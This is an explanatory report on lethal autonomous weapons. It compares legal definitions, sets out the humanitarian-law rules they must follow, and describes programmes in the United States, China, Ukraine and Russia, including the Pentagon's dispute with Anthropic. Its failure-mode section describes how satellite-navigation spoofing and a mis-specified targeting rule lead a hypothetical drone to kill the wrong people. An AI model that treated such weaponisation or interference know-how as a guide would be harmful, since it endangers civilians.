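# Lethal autonomous weapons: national programmes, hacking, and failures in turning the laws of war into machine rules

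## What an autonomous weapon is and which laws it must obey

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person still decides whether to switch it on, where to send it and what kinds of object it may strike, but the machine determines which object it hits and when. Some autonomous weapons, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Newer ones combine cheap drones with image-recognition software. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while campaigners call them killer robots.

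International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every attack with an autonomous weapon. Its duties fall on people, not on the weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the relevant rules, is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is therefore responsible for choices that the machine has not yet made. Much of the controversy is about whether anyone can responsibly activate a weapon on those terms.

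### From sensor to strike

An engagement goes through the same steps whether people or machines perform them. A sensor, such as a camera, radar or radio receiver, turns part of the surroundings into numbers. Detection software picks out whatever differs from the background, and tracking software links those detections over time, so that the system follows one moving lorry rather than a hundred separate blobs. Classification software, now often a neural network trained on labelled pictures, then assigns the object a category such as "tank" and a score. The system compares the result with its target profile, the set of measurable features it treats as marking a target, and with any limits on area and time. If several objects fit, it selects one. The last steps are deciding to attack and guiding the missile, shell or drone to the target.

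Software can take over any of these steps, and much of that is uncontroversial. An autopilot, for example, does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon. A weapon is autonomous if software selects the target and engages it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this definition the "standard view" and find it among governments, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL.

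A classification score measures how closely an image resembles the training pictures with a given label, so a tank whose crew is trying to surrender may score as high as one in action. Even if a system has a low error rate, most of the objects it flags may be misidentified. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 vehicles using a road in a day are military, and that a system detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles. It will flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than two thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian, even though it classifies about 98% of the traffic correctly.

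### Competing definitions

The American definition comes from the Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", including systems that an operator watches and can override. The 2012 text, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said "human operator". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that removing "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot selected is semi-autonomous.

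This wording may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on September 3, but Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated November 3, still quote the 2023 text as the American definition, so a revised one had probably not appeared by then. Under the 2023 wording, a program that proposes targets for an officer's approval is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spends two seconds on each. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

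States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have negotiated over LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's report contains the nearest thing to an international definition. The group adopted it by consensus on September 4, 2026, as its chair later told United Nations delegates. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128. Paragraph 25 of the report, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention from their operator, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

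Before the adoption, the chair read several understandings into the record, which are preserved in a machine-made United Nations transcript. Under these, the paragraph is a "working characterization" based on what a system is capable of. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The chair also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, and leave it to find the members. A "specific group of targets" is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. By implication, a weapon that can strike only such a group falls outside the characterization. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had no such exception in its clause on target parameters. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons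 relies on almost the same phrase and needs the same narrow reading. Otherwise "every tank in this valley" would count as a target group that the operator had selected, and hardly any weapon would be autonomous.

Negotiators struggled for years with the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes how the chair kept the word but added that non-lethal use does not take a system out of the characterization. Lundgren and Wood object that the lethality condition excludes very little, since even a weapon that targets only missiles can kill people when the debris lands on houses. They consider the UN wording far too broad, while the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls it workable and warns against narrowing it. The ICRC wants a definition broad enough that the rules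 cover every dangerous system, whereas Lundgren and Wood want terms that separate systems with different problems.

Britain once used a much more demanding definition. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood think the definition looks made to fit the denial. That seems right, since nobody could build such a system at the time and the promise therefore didn't limit what Britain could do. A 2022 British document softened the wording. The 2017 definition has also become harder to apply, because software can now take an order in plain English and plan from it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it understands the order.

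In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another strict definition: an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, may also be able to change its own rules of behaviour, and can "identify, select or attack" a target alone. Lundgren and Wood reply that this makes every autonomous weapon illegal by definition, because a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field could never pass the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Their objection seems too strong, because the definition says only that a weapon may be able to change its rules. It does require the ability to change internal states, but any tracking computer does this when it updates its estimate of where a target is.

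### Four test cases

None of the four weapons below would count as autonomous under the British wording of 2017. The other definitions divide them as follows.

| Weapon | US directive | UN characterization | Taddeo and Blanchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the directive's rules exempt mines | Doubtful | No |
| Anti-radiation missile | Yes, if it can find a radar for itself | Yes, if it can find a radar for itself | Probably |
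| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | Yes, if it can cause deaths | Probably |
| Drone that loses its link | No, while it can only hold the operator's target | Probably not, on the same condition | Probably |

Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous weapons on the standard view, because a mine explodes when a weight presses its plate, without anyone choosing the victim. Mines fit the UN draft text less easily because it uses the verb "identify", which the chair put back around the turn of 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child, so calling its response identification stretches the word. Still, the mine has a very crude target profile, which is a weight on the plate.

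An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio waves from an enemy radar. If the crew has located one radar and the missile can fly only to that one, a person has selected the target. Some missiles can instead fly into an area and attack any radar whose signal matches a stored list, in which case the missile selects the target. The UN reading classifies a weapon by what it can do, so a missile with both modes counts as an autonomous weapon even when the crew uses the simpler one.

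A missile may reach a warship within seconds of appearing over the horizon. In automatic mode, the ship's defence system detects, tracks and fires at it while the crew watches and has a chance to stop the system. The definitions agree on this case, and it raises the least concern because the targets are fast objects over open sea and few civilian objects look like them.

The drone is the hardest case. Its pilot marks a lorry, and as the drone dives, jamming (drowning the signal in noise) cuts the radio link. On-board software keeps the lorry in view and steers the last few hundred metres. A person chose that lorry, so the weapon resembles a homing missile. But if smoke hides the lorry for two seconds and the software is programmed to lock on to the next similar shape, the machine selects the new target. A drone with this software looks the same as one without it, and a software update can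 turn one into the other. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, though strict, is the widest of the three on this point, because "identify, select *or* attack" covers a drone that only finishes an attack its pilot began.

### The rules of the battlefield

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I states it, and Article 52 defines military objectives as objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances of the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, but civilian objects can also become military objectives through use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike arrives.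 By then it is no longer a lawful target, although it looks the same. For this reason the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. An ammunition lorry in an empty field raises no difficulty, but if it stops beside a full block of flats, the commander has to estimate how many people are inside and what the blast would do to them, then judge whether stopping this load on this day justifies that harm. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against ammunition. The advantage also depends on the wider battle, which a camera above the street cannot show.

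Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose the means and methods that spare civilians most, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A pilot about to bomb a bridge may have to turn away on seeing refugees step on to it, even if the weapon is already armed. An autonomous weapon can meet the duty to call off an attack only if it can detect the refugees itself, or if a person can monitor its sensor feed and stop it in time, which is not possible for a drone without a radio link.

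Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The facts that protect a person are often less visible than the facts that mark one as a target. A rifleman lying unconscious in a ditch, for example, still has every feature that marked him as a target a minute earlier, including his uniform and the rifle in his hand, but attacking him is now a grave crime. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of such violations, against the wounded and the surrendering as well as civilians. This is a judgement about likely use, not a measurement.

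Some states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, still binds them to the basic rules, but there is dispute over how much of the detail it includes. In September 2026, Turkey's delegation told the UN experts that accepting their text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, IHL may permit a strike on a mortar team 300 metres from a school, while that week's orders require a general's approval for any strike within 500 metres of one. If an autonomous weapon fires without that approval, the strike violates the orders but not necessarily the law. An unlawful attack remains unlawful even if the orders permit it.

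Restraint can be the ethical choice even where both law and orders allow an attack. The law of war does not forbid shooting an enemy soldier who is bathing in a river, because he remains a combatant, but many soldiers would not take the shot. An engineer who wants to make a weapon "ethical" therefore has to say whether its software should follow law, orders or ethics. The law is stricter outside armed conflict, where police may use lethal force only as a last resort and when it is absolutely necessary. The ICRC thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet that standard.

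### Interference, malfunction and wrong rules

An autonomous weapon may kill the wrong people because of outside interference, a malfunction, or a mis-specified rule, which the weapon follows correctly but which does not match what the law requires or the commander intended. Official lists of causes tend not to separate these clearly. The 2012 American directive, as quoted by FAS, named human error, malfunctions, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, among other causes. A rule that misstates the law but runs as written would presumably count as "human error", which gives an investigator little idea where to look.

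A hypothetical small drone circles above a road for three hours and dives on vehicles carrying enemy troops. No sensor can directly detect the legal category "military objective", so the designers used a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for it. If the camera detects at least six people with rifles boarding a vehicle, the drone treats that vehicle as a target for two hours. The drone must stay within a set area and stop targeting any vehicle it loses from view.

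An enemy transmitter sends the drone false satellite-navigation signals, a technique called spoofing. The drone miscalculates its position by eight kilometres and patrols a road behind its own side's lines, where it detects eight armed soldiers climbing into a lorry and kills them. This failure counts as interference, because the camera, the recognition software and the targeting rule all worked as designed, but an outsider supplied a false position.

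In another case, the signals are genuine. The drone marks a troop lorry as a target, and the lorry drives into a tunnel. The drone is designed to delete the target at that point, but a memory fault keeps the entry and attaches it to the next vehicle that comes out, a milk tanker, which the drone destroys. This is a malfunction because the rule was clear, no enemy interfered, and the weapon did something its design forbids.

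On the third day everything works. Seven soldiers with rifles board a village bus, ride for twenty minutes and get off. Families then get on. The drone has kept the bus in view throughout, and it attacks because its rule counts the bus as a target if it "has carried troops within two hours". The legal test is what the bus is doing now. The drone's log records no intrusion or fault, and every other copy of the drone would have done the same. Better navigation or a sharper camera would not have saved anyone. Only a different rule, or a person looking at the bus before the strike, would have helped.

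Some failures are hard to place in a single category. Image-recognition software learns to identify a troop lorry from examples rather than from a description written by its designers. If it mistakes a school bus for a lorry without any enemy interference, the error looks like a malfunction, because the software was designed to recognise lorries. But if the army accepted the software knowing that it misidentifies 2% of civilian vehicles, it accepted such errors in advance, and the fault lies more with the rule that let the software fire without human approval. A failure can also have more than one cause. The spoofed drone might have survived the false signal if its designers had required it to check its position against landmarks. Some wrongful killings fit none of the three categories. A commander who knowingly sends a properly working weapon against a village commits an ordinary war crime,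 which the weapon's autonomy does not help explain.

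## Programmes in the United States and China

Governments seldom disclose how much a weapon does by itself, so any comparison of national programmes depends on what counts as evidence. The scale below has four steps.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Announced research | A published contract or programme description |
| Tested prototype | A test report or outside observer's account that separates what the machine did from what its operators did |
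| Weapon fielded with human approval of each attack | Deliveries to combat units, plus training material or operators' accounts that describe the approval |
| Weapon fielded without that approval | An official admission, orders, weapon logs or recovered software showing that the machine selected its own targets in service |

The scale rates a particular weapon against a particular kind of target, not a whole country. The American and Chinese navies both reached the top of the scale long ago with their ships' automatic missile defences, but this doesn't show where drones that hunt vehicles or people would rank.

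Fielding a weapon that can attack without human approval is by far the hardest step to prove. A software update can remove the need for approval, so nobody can tell from seeing a drone in a parade whether it still needs it. In a sales brochure, "autonomous" may mean only that the aircraft takes off and navigates alone, and the company has an interest in leaving that vague. Budgets record what officials hope to buy. For example, Congress gave the Pentagon a large one-off sum in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

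### American prototypes and the Replicator drones

Some of the best-documented American prototypes come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. In September 2023, software from another programme, Air Combat Evolution, flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA disclosed the flights in April 2024 and said the safety pilots on board never had to switch the software off. The flights tested a prototype AI pilot, but they were hardly a test of an autonomous weapon, since the organisers had chosen the opponent and neither aircraft fired. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, studies how an enemy could attack the AI in such systems.

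Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. The initiative aimed to move uncrewed systems beyond prototypes and field thousands of them by August 2025. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and planners also hoped that China would have to use an expensive interceptor on each cheap drone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million from other accounts, secured another $200 million for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

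At the deadline the military had hundreds of systems, not thousands. The Research Service takes that figure from one former defence official, while DefenseScoop (2025), a trade publication, attributes it to several current and former ones. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. According to Responsible Statecraft, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. His testimony doesn't strictly contradict the lower count, because he claimed progress rather than delivery. The Pentagon has released little about Replicator, citing operational security, and some members of Congress complained that they too had trouble getting information.

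Even an exact count of deliveries would not show how many were autonomous weapons. Hicks had said Replicator systems might include sensor pods and supply vehicles. The systems the Pentagon confirmed include the Ghost-X, a small helicopter drone used mainly for reconnaissance, and the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Switchblade's operator picks the target on a video feed and can call off the dive, so it belongs on the third step, fielded with human approval.

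Swarming is less developed. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command, and one official said the second batch of purchases would probably concentrate on software that lets systems collaborate "to create lethal effects". But in January 2026 the Research Service still expected that deploying swarms would need further advances in AI, communications or both. Replicator delivered weapons and bought autonomy software, but the public record doesn't show units using the two together to select targets.

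### The $54.6 billion request

In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) described officials at that point as "tight-lipped" about what the group had achieved.

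The figure is a poor measure of spending on autonomous weapons. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and operations. That would include unarmed drones. The official also said that the request consolidates oversight of these efforts for the first time, so part of the increase may come from grouping existing activities together.

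Congress has not supplied most of the money. In October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A month later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill meant to contain it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*), but he left room for a smaller one. Senate appropriators have instead proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the regular budget, spread across the services (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). This is less than 6% of what the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation, but about 13 times DAWG's entire 2026 budget. The committee's bill has not become law.

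### A drone office and a planned command

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put most drone programmes under a new office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. Its director answers to the deputy secretary of defense and oversees how the military develops, buys, fields and maintains these systems. The office covers small aerial drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that guides them (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). It shares responsibility for underwater drones with the Pentagon's submarine manager.

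The largest programmes remain with the armed services because they follow a separate approval process set by law. These programmes include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's medium-sized uncrewed ship.

Three months later, on September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a promise that it will have "service-like authorities". U.S. services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct forces in war. The new command would apparently do some of both, since Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" so that soldiers and engineers can change a drone quickly after seeing how it performs. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a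 year to do the preparatory work. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

In early December the command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the deadlines in a memo that West and Strasiser had signed two days earlier, on November 30. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31, send President Trump a candidate for commander by January 7, 2027, and have an initial capability by October 1, 2027. A new unified combatant command needs legislation. If Congress passes none, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which suggests that they would go ahead with something smaller.

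The Senate Armed Services Committee had put a robotics command into its draft defence policy bill in June, well before Hegseth's speech. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, says the draft requires the command, but the committee's own summary describes the bill as "permitting" it. Money may be a bigger obstacle than opposition in Congress. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, points out that the start-up funds are supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

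These organisations are good evidence of what the Pentagon intends and of its impatience with its own purchasing system, but they don't justify placing any drone higher on the scale. Showing that the United States has fielded drones that pick out vehicles or people without approval would require other evidence.

American policy does not rule out that last step. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each attack. Liang notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would keep the phrase but add requirements, including a record of the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators with access to these records could determine whether a person or the software chose a target. Liang considers it uncertain whether Congress will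 pass the draft.

### The January memo and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's attitude to risk in an AI strategy memo dated January 9, 2026, issued under the department's secondary name, the Department of War (2026). In it, he orders seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration due within six months. Two directly concern weapons. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Both count as announced research on the four-step scale because the memo describes no weapon and reports no test.

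The memo's instructions on speed may matter more than its projects. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its users intend. The memo lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Most of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons come from a directive, not a statute, including the rule that senior officials must review some of these weapons before approving them. Hegseth did not say that the board could waive that review, but the memo's wording does not rule it out. The Senate draft would write the review into law, so the board could not waive it.

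The memo also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. Under such terms, the military may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, would not accept this for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the company would object to the weapons only until its models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

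On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut the company off from the military and its contractors, and allowed six months to remove its models. Hours later, American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran, according to Wall Street Journal and Axios reports cited by Hiebert. Claude ran inside Palantir's decision-making platform, Maven Smart System, where it helped with intelligence assessments and strike planning. If people selected the targets, this use doesn't make Maven an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do later and who gets to decide.

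OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. Its national security chief defended the deal by saying that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, whereas autonomous weapons need to run their software on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link but much weaker for one that still has it, because a model in a data centre could select the target and send it to the drone. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned within days. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, warned of a "race to the bottom" if contracts go to the first company willing to cross such lines, and expected the effect to reach rival countries too.

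Courts have since split on the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, not whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful.

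### What is known about China

China has no equivalent of the American budget disputes and congressional briefings, so outsiders have to rely on purchasing notices, patents, state television and exhibitions. From these they can learn a lot about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants, but very little about what its units can do.

Purchasing notices are the best of the sources on China's programmes. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had issued since 2022. Hiebert quotes their conclusion that the PLA is "prototyping" AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". A request proves that part of the army wanted a product and was prepared to pay for it, but not that the supplier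 delivered it or that it worked, let alone that soldiers now use it without approving each attack. Hiebert goes further and calls China "way ahead" in some areas of capability, but names no test or deployment that would support this for autonomous weapons.

China has at least flight-tested drone swarms. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launches loitering munitions from a bank of tubes. These public demonstrations established that the drones can fly in formation, but not that they can choose what to attack. Larger uncrewed combat aircraft appeared in Beijing's military parade of September 2025. The parade confirmed that China has built the airframes, but the public can only infer whether the aircraft fly missions under remote control, follow a crewed fighter's orders or select targets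 themselves.

State television provides less evidence. One video from July 2025 shows armed robot dogs in combat drills, which is some evidence of a prototype, but viewers can't tell from the footage whether a person was aiming. Another video is a computer rendering of an autonomous "mothership" that launches drones and missiles from orbit.

Commercial companies do much of the PLA's AI work. In a separate 2025 study of AI-related PLA contract awards, CSET found that nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two awards were firms reporting no state ownership. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle running on a model from DeepSeek, a private AI company. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the patents and tenders it examined existed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company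 may not have been involved in the vehicle. A Chinese arms maker can adapt such a model without negotiating over permitted uses, which were the subject of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The PLA's reasons for wanting so much automation are also partly guesswork. The CSET researchers suggest that one motive is Chinese leaders' distrust of their own commanders. By Hiebert's account, President Xi Jinping has purged more than half of those commanders since 2022. Distrust is a plausible reason for moving decisions from officers to software, although a leader who thinks the officers are corrupt might also doubt the software they bought.

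Beijing has at times supported an international ban, and Hiebert calls its position strategically ambiguous. The ambiguity shrinks considerably once one reads China's definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, Chinese diplomats listed five basic characteristics of the weapons they had in mind:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
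- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five, a drone that hunts lorries by itself falls outside the definition if it has a working recall button. So does one that attacks only tanks, because it is not indifferent to its target. A weapon that kills regardless of target is already unlawful under the rule of distinction, and few commanders would want one that they could not stop. Like the British definition of 2017, the Chinese one therefore describes a weapon that the government proposing it had little reason to build, and a treaty based on it would restrict almost none of the projects described above. In 2018 China also limited its support to a ban on using such weapons, which would leave it free to develop and build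 them.

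## Programmes in Ukraine, Russia and other states, and how the technology spreads

The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced most of the public evidence about autonomy in combat. Both armies depend on drones and jam each other's radio links, and technicians take apart whatever falls without exploding.

### Why jamming favours drones that finish an attack alone

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its nose camera and steers it into the target by radio. The link is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and is closest to any jammer protecting the target. If the video freezes two seconds before impact, a moving lorry will probably escape.

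Fibre-optic drones avoid this problem by unspooling a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jammers cannot affect this link. Between January and late September 2026, Ukraine authorised 231 new models of this kind, almost as many as its 238 new strike copters, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). These figures don't show how many drones are in use. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once advised the Ukrainian government, explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that the cable's weight reduces both the explosive a drone can carry and its time in the air.

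The alternative is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works. In a simple system, software stores the patch of image around the mark, finds the best match in each new video frame, measures how far it has moved, and corrects the drone's course. The drone can then still reach the target if the radio link fails. Simple trackers may lose the object when it passes through a shadow. Newer ones use a neural network to recognise it and pick it up again, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

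Terminal guidance steers a weapon to an object without determining whether it should be attacked. The software on the ordinary Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, doesn't classify the object. Bondar reports that the software follows something that moves and stands out from the background. If medics climb aboard the marked lorry after the link fails, the drone will still hit it.

Jamming gives an army a reason to automate a drone's final approach, and to automate the search as well when the target is far away. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that an attacker without satellite links or a chain of relays can hit only fixed objects deep in enemy territory, using coordinates it already has. To hit a moving train there, the drone would have to find it on its own.

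### What Ukraine's drones decide

In March 2025 Bondar put the success rate of drones with this guidance, in which software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, at about 70–80%, up from 10–20%, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for roughly $70, claims a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade, though that figure is preliminary. Pilots may also save the modules for their most promising missions, which would exaggerate the benefit. A large improvement is still plausible because the software removes one of the most common reasons for a miss. One pilot told Reuters that without the software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

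The number of AI-guided drones in use is less certain. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a figure of about 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, but Bondar warned that the true total might be much higher. She estimated that the military aimed to have guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would have been about a million. The Kyiv Independent later described the technology as fairly standard on FPV drones but gave no total.

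People still choose the targets in nearly all of these attacks. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew them manually until software took over the final approach. Ukraine's ordinary guided FPV drones therefore belong on the third of the four steps, which covers weapons fielded with human approval of each attack.

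Developers have tried to extend the final approach to a hundred kilometres or more. In one test in western Ukraine, people selected a car as the target, and a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed it from every angle. The V-BAT passed the pictures to a cheaper attack drone, the D4, which flew alone and used them to find the car. Rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone went off course for about 20 minutes before recovering without help.

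Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed the tests in July 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Because the tests are against a real enemy, it is hard to class the systems as either prototypes or fielded weapons. But the tests don't show that Ukraine uses the systems routinely, and nobody had reported deaths from them by late August.

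### Russia's Lancet, V2U and Molniya

Russian manufacturers often promise more autonomy than anyone can confirm. Since 2021 Kronshtadt has promoted a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones, but Bondar found no evidence that Russia had fielded the swarm. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet loitering munition, advertises better recognition and guidance. One Lancet operator described software that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone thought its manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

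The cheaper Molniya has spread faster. Its builders first made it in garages from foam and plywood, and the Russian government later paid for mass production. The basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. All mass-produced Molniyas have some form of terminal guidance, but in the usual version an operator marks the target.

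The V2U is a stronger candidate for the top step. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other way to contact an operator. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robotics, which reportedly ran a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available object-recognition network. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The recognition software is more important evidence for this than the missing modem, which alone would not justify the conclusion because a missile flying to stored coordinates needs no modem either.

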